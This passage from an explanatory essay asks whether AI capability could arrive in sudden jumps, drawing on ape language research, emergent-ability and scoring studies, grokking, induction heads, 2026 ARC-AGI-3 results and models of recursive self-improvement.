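Suppose a breeder has chosen dogs by coat colour for a century and then starts choosing them for speed. The first few litters will probably get faster very quickly. We can't infer much from those gains about a breeder who has always chosen dogs for speed, and Christiano thinks AI development is more like that second case. Developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early.

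Christiano's argument depends on developers noticing simple changes that would improve AI. In the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one participant thought that simple changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that the real question was whether people would overlook comparable changes to AI. They might, because the first stage of a language model's training rewards predicting text, which isn't the same as doing science, and developers mostly see the abilities that their tests cover. Christiano's argument therefore weakens the ape precedent but doesn't show that AI progress has to be smooth.

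The cultural explanation also suggests that language models have already had much of the benefit of accumulated learning. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that each animal starts learning almost from scratch, and that nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Once people could build on their predecessors' learning, progress sped up sharply because so much had previously gone to waste. A language model is trained on a large part of humanity's accumulated writing before anyone uses it. Some learning may still go to waste, since much of what a model works out during a task is lost when the task ends. If developers found a reliable way for millions of copies to keep and pool such discoveries, the gain might be large, and it could come much faster than human culture did.

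### Teaching apes to talk

If culture were the only difference between humans and other apes, an ape raised among people should learn their language, at least in signs. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, tested this in the 1970s with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. From the age of two weeks, Nim lived with people who used American Sign Language with him and moulded his hands into signs. A sign counted as learned only after three observers had separately seen Nim use it unprompted and he had done so on five days in a row. By September 1977, he had learned 125 signs.

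Nim's teachers recorded 19,203 combinations of two or more signs, and the order of the signs wasn't random. In two-sign requests such as "tickle me", he put the verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after it 158 times. Terrace recalls in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* (Columbia University Press) that he submitted an article to *Science* claiming that a chimpanzee could create a sentence.

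Terrace's team then studied the videotapes. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) reported that Nim's teachers had unknowingly prompted most of what he signed. About 39% of his replies only repeated some or all of the teacher's last signs, compared with 18% of utterances by children at a similar stage. He often signed at the same time as his teacher, which children rarely do. His utterances averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 signs and didn't get longer over 19 months, while children's grow steadily. His longest, which began "give orange me give eat orange me eat orange", had 16 signs but conveyed very little.

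Terrace and colleagues found similar prompting in films of other signing apes. They also questioned a famous example from the chimpanzee Washoe, who signed "water bird" when a researcher pointed to a swan and asked what it was. Washoe may have invented a name for the swan or just signed "water" and "bird" separately because she saw both.

The evidence from Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980, is harder to dismiss. From infancy he heard English and watched his caretakers point to lexigrams, abstract symbols that each stand for a word. He learned both without drills, and his board eventually had 395 symbols, according to *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*. In *Language comprehension in ape and child*, Savage-Rumbaugh, Murphy and colleagues (1993) gave Kanzi, then eight, and a two-year-old girl the same 660 spoken requests, such as to put pine needles in the refrigerator. For 416 of Kanzi's requests, the speaker stood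 behind a one-way mirror so they couldn't direct him with a glance. *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?* reports that Kanzi got 74% right and the girl 65%.

Most of these requests don't test grammar, because someone who knows only the words "pine needles" and "refrigerator" could guess what to do. Twenty pairs do test it, because the two requests in each pair differ only in word order, as with pouring the Coke in the lemonade and pouring the lemonade in the Coke. The experimenters scored Kanzi's responses to 31 of these 40 requests as fully correct. The psychologist Clive Wynne called the scoring far too generous. When someone asked Kanzi to pour juice into an egg, for instance, he sniffed and shook the bowl with the egg in it, and needed to hear the request several times.

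Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, reviewed the disputed cases and judged that Kanzi had understood both requests in 14 of the 20 pairs. An animal that knew all the nouns but guessed the order would get about five pairs right. Kanzi's hesitations also look more like distraction or puzzlement than confusion about which object goes into which. The result still depends on human judgements of ambiguous behaviour, but it is good evidence that he used English word order.

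Kanzi did much worse with another very simple piece of grammar, treating two things as a single object of the verb. The linguist Robert Truswell picked out requests that require this, such as "Fetch the oil and the tomato". *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* (Planer, 2023) reports that Kanzi carried out four of the 18 usable requests correctly, or 22%, compared with about 72% for all the requests together. In the other 14, he ignored one of the two things. The sample is small, but it tests an important ability, since people build sentences of any length by joining words into units and those units into larger ones.

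Growing up with language clearly helped Kanzi, but it didn't make him a talker. So culture can't be the whole explanation, and some biological difference must limit how much of it an ape can absorb. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) leaves open the possibility that a better upbringing could do more, since nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought. Kanzi could still follow a good deal of human talk when it concerned familiar things he could fetch, pour or tickle.

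### People trying to understand bonobos

People have also had trouble understanding other apes. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) tried to work out what wild bonobos mean when they combine calls. Berthet spent five months in the Democratic Republic of the Congo collecting some 700 recordings. For each, she noted about 300 details about the situation, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted (Scientific American, *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*). The team then treated calls made in similar situations as similar in meaning.

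Berthet and colleagues looked for combinations of bonobo calls in which one call changes the meaning of the other. In "former pianist", for example, the first word changes the meaning of the second, whereas a Danish pianist is both Danish and a pianist. They concluded that bonobos combine calls in a way comparable to "former pianist". In their interpretation, a peep means roughly "I would like to" and a whistle "let's stay together", and bonobos use the two together in delicate social situations.

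In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) tested the statistical method by running it on coin tosses instead of observations. It found patterns in 34.5% of these meaningless datasets, compared with the roughly 5% expected of a sound method. When the simulated data had the same gaps as the real data, it found patterns in 84.3%. They also shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times, and about 26% of the shuffles separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did.

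This removes most of the support for the 2025 claim, but it doesn't show that bonobos can't combine meanings. Some combinations had only five recordings. The shuffling test also failed to show that different call types, even single calls, are used in different circumstances, so it may be too weak to detect much in a dataset like this. Playing calls back to the animals would be a more direct test. The New York Times (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment, some chimpanzees leapt into a tree when they heard two calls that researchers think together form a snake alarm, while either call alone drew only a brief glance. Even that pair might be two separate messages from one animal. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* discusses this explanation for a similar pair of bird calls, one raising an alert and the other summoning help.

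So although people are more intelligent than bonobos, intelligence alone hasn't made them fluent in bonobo calls, and they still can't say with confidence what a peep followed by a whistle means.

### A machine brought up on human writing

The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly seven million years ago, and their ways of communicating developed apart. People have much more influence over how language models communicate than apes had over the first humans, because the models learn from human writing and people can reward them for being easy to follow. People can also ask a model to explain something again more simply, or train its successor to explain things better. None of this guarantees that a model's private reasoning will stay readable, but the total breakdown in communication between species is a poor guide to what will happen between people and a machine.

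The evidence that humans differ in kind from other animals can also count against expecting a second such difference. If Penn and colleagues are right, people can already combine symbols and relations in ways other animals can't. A system that does this faster, or with more of them at once, needn't differ in kind from people. Someone who expects a second break has to say what the new ability would be, and comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't identify it.

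The comparison with apes does show that similar brains can lead to enormously different results, and that the less capable side may have little say in what happens next. This part of the analogy doesn't depend on a communication gap, since chimpanzees would still have lost much of their forest even if they had understood the loggers.

Kanzi's mistakes also suggest what such a gap might be like for the less capable side. He recognised the words "oil" and "tomato", fetched only one of them, and may not have known that he had missed anything. People supervising a more capable system could likewise understand each sentence in a report, act on the part they had grasped, and feel no confusion that would prompt them to ask again. Their overall record might look as good as Kanzi's 72%. Somebody would have to test the difficult constructions separately, as Truswell did, to discover the problem.

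## Abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Biologists studying whether human intelligence arrived in a jump have only a few living species to compare. AI researchers can train language models of many sizes in much the same way and test each one, and they can also test copies of a single model saved during training. Since the early 2020s, they have reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly, some as models got larger and others as a single model was trained.

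### The 2022 list of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As models grow, their scores stay close to random guessing until they pass some threshold, then rise well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise.

The examples came from published results for five families of models: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved problems followed by a new one. The table gives the model size at which some of the scores rose above chance. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that a network learns during training.

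| Task | Model family | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 |
| A similar arithmetic test | LaMDA | 68 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 |

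The last row shows that flat performance across model sizes can be misleading. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, after Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

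Some entries on the list were ways of using a model. Asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than asking for the answer alone only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved much larger ones. Here, the larger models became easier for people to work with, which is the opposite of what the claim about lost communication predicts.

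These abilities also don't appear at a fixed model size. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA scored near chance at their largest sizes, PaLM did better with only 62 billion parameters, possibly because it had better training data. Researchers first got instruction training to work in a 68-billion-parameter model, then in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. People later rated a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback above much larger models. A developer could therefore cross the threshold for an ability by improving the data or the training method.

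### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of right tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
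| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Progress looks steady when researchers count correct tokens, but if they give credit only for perfect answers, the score stays near zero at first and then climbs quickly. If an answer has ten tokens and the model has an independent probability *p* of getting each one right, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 11 percentage points to the share of perfect answers, while the smaller rise from 0.8 to 0.99 adds about 80.

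*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the reported jumps appear because an answer is scored as correct only if every token is right. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so the chance of getting *n* tokens right in a row is e raised to the power −*n* × the average loss. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, but when the answer is long, the chance of getting all of it right stays near zero and then rises steeply.

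Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, even though the answer is a single letter. The usual score gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. A model that gives the right option 24% and a wrong one 26% gets no credit, but it gets full credit if the two figures swap.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers the same but scored them by how many tokens needed changing, instead of by whether the whole answer was right. With the new scoring, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score. Short tests can miss an ability this weak. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on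 100 questions, but on 10,000 questions it would get about ten right.

The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. The researchers also produced apparent jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

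The same arithmetic can be applied to one of the best-known jumps, in three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and the models got each digit right independently, the chance of getting a digit right would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. That chance rose by about 21 percentage points over the first increase in size, which was about one doubling, and by about 50 points over the second, which was almost four doublings, or about 13 points per doubling. By this rough measure, progress was slower during the "jump" than before it.

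### What the scoring argument leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

The ten-token example explains the shape of the curve if *p* rises, but not why *p* rises or why it reaches 0.9 at one scale and not at another. Its assumption of independence is also false in practice, since a model that fails to carry a digit may get several digits wrong at once. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number won't reach the right person. If a model's whole answers suddenly become reliable, people may start using it for work they wouldn't have given it before, even if *p* had been rising smoothly.

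The best evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text, and compared them by loss instead of size on 12 English and Chinese tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

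On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token, and then its scores began to improve.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also used scores without a cutoff. One was the probability the model gave to the right option, which stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts complete confidence in a random option averages 1.5, and one that gives each option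 25% scores 0.75, although both would pick the right answer only by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, so some of the smooth progress they found may have come from a drop in false confidence.

Scores were flat for models with losses above the threshold, then rose gradually as loss fell below it. Extending the flat line would not have predicted the rise. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites this result against the view that the jumps are only an artefact of scoring.

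An average score can stay flat while the scores behind it change. Suppose that as models grow, their scores on the easy half of a four-option test rise from 30% to 35% to 40%. On the hard half, their scores fall from 20% to 15% to 10%, because better models choose plausible wrong answers more often. The average stays at 25%, the same as guessing. When scores on the hard half start to rise, the average rises suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns about this kind of mixing. It recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the scoring method changes, the questions are split into groups or the prompt changes, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it.

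### Grokking: memorising first, generalising much later

Researchers have found mechanisms behind sudden jumps in ability most clearly in very small networks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained one to do division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers gave the network each number as a separate symbol with no built-in meaning. They trained it on half of the possible equations and kept the other half for testing.

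Within 1,000 training steps, the network was almost perfect on the equations it had seen. It showed very little ability to solve equations it had not seen until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". The improvement took up most of the run, but it looks sudden on a logarithmic scale because 100,000 steps and a million are close together.

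The delay depends on how much training data the network has. On a related task, when the training set contained between 25% and 30% of the equations, each percentage point removed lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the two scores rose more or less together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs did addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums, and trained on 30% of them. They found that it does roughly the following to add *a* and *b*:

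1. It turns each number into an angle, so that *a* becomes 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*.
2. It combines the two angles, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113. This equals 1 when *c* is the right answer and is lower for every other answer.
4. It does this with five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

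It needs several values of *k* because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With *k* = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five values of *k*, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% instead.

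They could then measure how much of the method was in place at each stage of training. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data. The circular method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, while the test score barely moved. The score then rose sharply between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, as the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering.

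Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes largely to weight decay, a common training setting that pushes a network's connection strengths towards zero. The circular method can work with weaker connections than a memorised table, so it gradually replaces the table. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues saw grokking in their division experiment without weight decay, so there must be other ways for it to happen.

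These tiny networks had one neat rule to find, so they may not tell us much about large language models. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking in networks trained on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual set-up. Language models also rarely see a small set of examples thousands of times, the situation that produces the longest delays.

Grokking offers a small example of how a familiar method can look alien. Networks also grok modular multiplication, but for years researchers thought that the method was messier and harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they had been analysing it with the wrong mathematical tool. The network uses a trick that mathematicians have known for centuries, turning multiplication into addition much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3²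 and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

### Induction heads

Ordinary language models also go through a sudden change during training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training to study in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better once it has read more of the same passage. They measured this ability by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage.

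Early in training, the model's loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose to about 0.4, where it stayed. The model had typically given the correct 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct 50th, and this ratio rose to about 1.5. More than three quarters of the model's final ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens formed in that window, which was only 1–2% of the training run for the larger models. The overall loss, which is averaged over thousands of tokens, also fell unusually fast then, producing a visible bump in its curve.

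At the same time, the models formed induction heads. These are attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice. After the change, the models gave "Dursley" a higher probability following the next "Mrs", so they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" but much better at predicting the repeated name "the Dursleys".

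An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token, so models with only one layer never formed induction heads. They never made the jump either. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could do both jobs, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because the team didn't run the removal test on them and had only about 15 saved copies of each, so something else may have changed at the same moment.

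The ten-token example can't explain this jump, because the jump appears in loss, which has no cutoff. But it happens during training, not as models get larger. Models of very different sizes went through it, as long as they had at least two layers, and ended up with about the same amount of in-context learning. The jump also made the models better at predicting human writing, so it brought them closer to human language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, uses induction heads as the prototypical circuit, a group of components that together perform one operation.

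### Phase transitions, and what emergence means

Researchers often describe sudden changes like these as phase transitions, like water turning to ice or steam. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for one in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare one letter at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words. Several statistics, including average word length and the number of correctly spelled words, shifted together at that point, even when plotted on a linear scale of training steps. The loss curve showed nothing unusual. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so all-or-nothing scoring may have produced some of the sharpness here too.

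Scores without a cutoff can also exaggerate a change. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines sharp jumps that appear when developers train a finished model further. In one case, the main measure jumped by 0.69 in a single step, while the gap between the underlying raw scores changed by only 0.009. The paper attributes the difference to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and concludes that no real phase transition occurred.

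A real change might also leave no trace in the loss. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) studied eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their loss fell along a single smooth curve, but the paper reports a transition in how the models' abilities relate to each other. It concludes that two models with the same loss can be in different phases. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed alike, but they compared scores on each test separately, so both findings could be true. Still, eight models are few to support a claim about a transition.

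Complexity scientists have a more basic objection to how the word "emergence" is used. Krakauer and colleagues point out that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treat emergence as the sudden appearance of an ability. In complexity science, the term means that a system has organised itself in a way that allows a new and much shorter description. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and volume, without following any of the molecules. This kind of change need not be sudden, and Krakauer and colleagues list rapid change as only one of five signs of emergence. Others include compressed internal representations and the use of an ability on new tasks.

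By this standard, a sudden rise in GPT-3's addition score isn't evidence of emergence unless somebody finds a new organisation inside the network. The small network that Nanda and colleagues analysed is a better candidate, because it uses five frequencies in place of a table of 12,769 sums. That organisation formed gradually. This objection matters for claims about a threshold of intelligence because a sudden rise in a score doesn't by itself show that a system has become a different kind of thing, though people tend to infer that it has.

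### Which jumps could have been predicted

The jumps in arithmetic were the easiest to predict. Researchers could have tracked how often smaller models got individual digits right on a large enough test, and extended that trend to estimate when whole answers would become reliable. But they would have had to choose the task in advance, which nobody can do for an ability they haven't thought of testing.

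The bend that Du and colleagues found on exam questions came without any such warning, because the probability of the right answer was as flat as the score before it. Once one model has crossed the threshold, a developer can use its loss to predict when the next model trained on the same data will cross it. Developers can't find the threshold this way for a test that no model has passed yet, and one developer's threshold doesn't apply to another who uses different data or splits text into tokens differently.

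Grokking has warning signs, but researchers found them too late to use them. Nanda and colleagues could measure the growth of the circular method only because they had already analyzed the finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. They say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Induction heads are easier to predict, because they have formed in the same window of training in so many models that a developer can expect them in the next one. This kind of forecast depends on precedent, so it doesn't help the first time something happens.

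Researchers are now looking for warning signs that don't require a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, describes a measure called the local learning coefficient, which estimates a network's effective complexity and can reveal differences between models with the same loss. It also reports work that identified internal features linked to harmful behaviour. These features sometimes revealed a problem before behavioural tests did, but not reliably enough to serve as an alarm.

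The choice of measure would matter just as much for a loss of communication. Suppose a supervisor must follow every step of a model's ten-step argument to approve it. If they have a 99% chance of following each step, they will understand the whole argument 90% of the time. If the model's writing gradually becomes harder to follow and that chance falls to 80%, they will understand the whole argument only 11% of the time. A developer who recorded only whether supervisors understood the whole argument might conclude that the model had suddenly become incomprehensible, when a step-by-step record would have shown a gradual decline over months.

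## ARC-AGI-3 and the pace of AI progress in 2026

Models learned most of the well-known emergent abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, years ago. A much larger rise came in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people could solve and AI at first could not. The best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March, and in November one scored 79%. Over the same months, AI companies reported that their systems were speeding up AI research, and some forecasters concluded that a far bigger acceleration was about a year away.

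### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar, turn-based, two-dimensional games. Players aren't told the rules, the controls or the aim. They have to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning by making moves and seeing what changes. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A language model receives each picture as text. Its input includes the level it has reached but not its score.

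ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, moved to games because its earlier puzzles were becoming less informative. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that launched the test, warned that models can overfit even carefully made static puzzles once developers train them on similar material. The paper also called ARC-AGI-3 the only general test of this kind that AI had not yet mastered.

Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. People can solve every game, but not everyone does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

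### From under 1% to 79%

ARC Prize tests models with a standard setup that is the same for every company, and sometimes with a setup adapted to one company's models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | |
| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
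| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

About 70% of the rise in percentage points came between July and September. But a score limited to between 0 and 100 tends to follow an S-shaped curve as it rises, so a step in the middle looks bigger than an equally hard step near either end. One way to allow for this is to divide the score by the difference between 100 and the score. This ratio was about 0.015 in June, 0.085 in July, 1.7 in September and 3.8 in November, so it grew by factors of 5.6, 20 and 2.2. GPT-6 Astra still made the largest step, but the step before it was also large.

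Scores rose steeply, with one unusually big step. ARC Prize went further and called Astra "a noticeable step-function change". It also noticed that models tend to play about as efficiently as people when they have understood the game, and badly when they haven't. This pattern would make scores rise abruptly even if understanding improved steadily. These observations are about change over calendar time, and looking for a jump over scale would require knowing how much computation went into training each model.

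### How much the setup contributed

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled its developers, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI found that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves.

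OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Later models gained even more. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed it, and at least 96.7% at every effort level with the adapted one. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 99.95% with the company's setup.

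The standard scores therefore understated what these models could do when set up well, and part of the rise after July was ability that models already had. But the setup doesn't explain the whole rise, since Astra beat Sol by 55 points with the standard setup and by about 60 with an adapted one, although the second comparison uses different sets of games. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a fair way to compare companies and thinks a truly general system should be able to handle it.

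### Counting years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything longer a large one.

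| Measure | Event | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight of explosive | Nuclear weapons | about 7,000 |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 |
| Flight speed | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 |
| Errors in recognising images | AlexNet, a neural network, 2012 | less than 10 |
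| Rating of the best chess program | Any program, 1984–2018 | less than 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that clearly and abruptly delivered more than a century of progress on some measure. AI Impacts had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so large jumps must be rarer in technology generally. The size of a jump can also depend heavily on which past trend the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, came about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they had already been growing faster than exponentially.

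ARC-AGI-3 has an extreme version of the same problem because it had existed for only a few months. The next table applies the method to GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup, treating the scores from March, June, July and September as if they were spaced two months apart.

| Assumed earlier trend | How early GPT-6 Astra's score came |
|---|---|
| Straight line from March to June, starting at 0.5% | 9 years |
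| Straight line from March to June, starting at 0.9% | 15 years |
| Straight line from June to July | 15 months |
| Ratio of score to missing score keeps multiplying as it did from June to July | 6 weeks |

Astra's score could therefore be a moderate discontinuity or only barely ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust only when the earlier trend is so clear that the new result couldn't plausibly be a continuation of it, and the trend on ARC-AGI-3 is far from that clear.

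A broader measure, Anthropic's AECI, has risen more slowly. AECI combines many test results into one index and is Anthropic's version of a public index from the research group Epoch AI. The evaluation group METR studied AECI during eleven weeks of work at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, which puts the index about eleven months ahead by AI Impacts' method. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4 times, or about five months ahead.

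Eleven months is small compared with the telegraph's jump. But this is a change in the speed of progress, which can matter more than a single jump. By AI Impacts' count, the first jet-propelled cars came no more than 25 years early, yet around the time they appeared, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. AI progress had already been speeding up somewhat. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that the length of software task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but saw no very large jumps.

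### The feedback equation

The usual argument for expecting something more dramatic is that AI can help build better AI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement, although two researchers complain in a note for METR (2026) that people define the term in very different ways.

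A simple equation captures the argument:

*dA/dt* = *k* × *A*ʳ

Here *A* is AI capability, *t* is time in years and *dA/dt* is the speed at which capability improves. The constant *k* sets the starting speed, and *r* describes how strongly current capability affects the speed of further improvement. When *A* doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 1.4 if *r* = 0.5, by 2 if *r* = 1 and by 2.8 if *r* = 1.5. Starting from *A* = 1 with *k* = 1 per year, capability grows as follows.

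| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first takes 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, so infinitely many fit into two years and the values grow to infinity. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years. With *r* = 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long as the one before.

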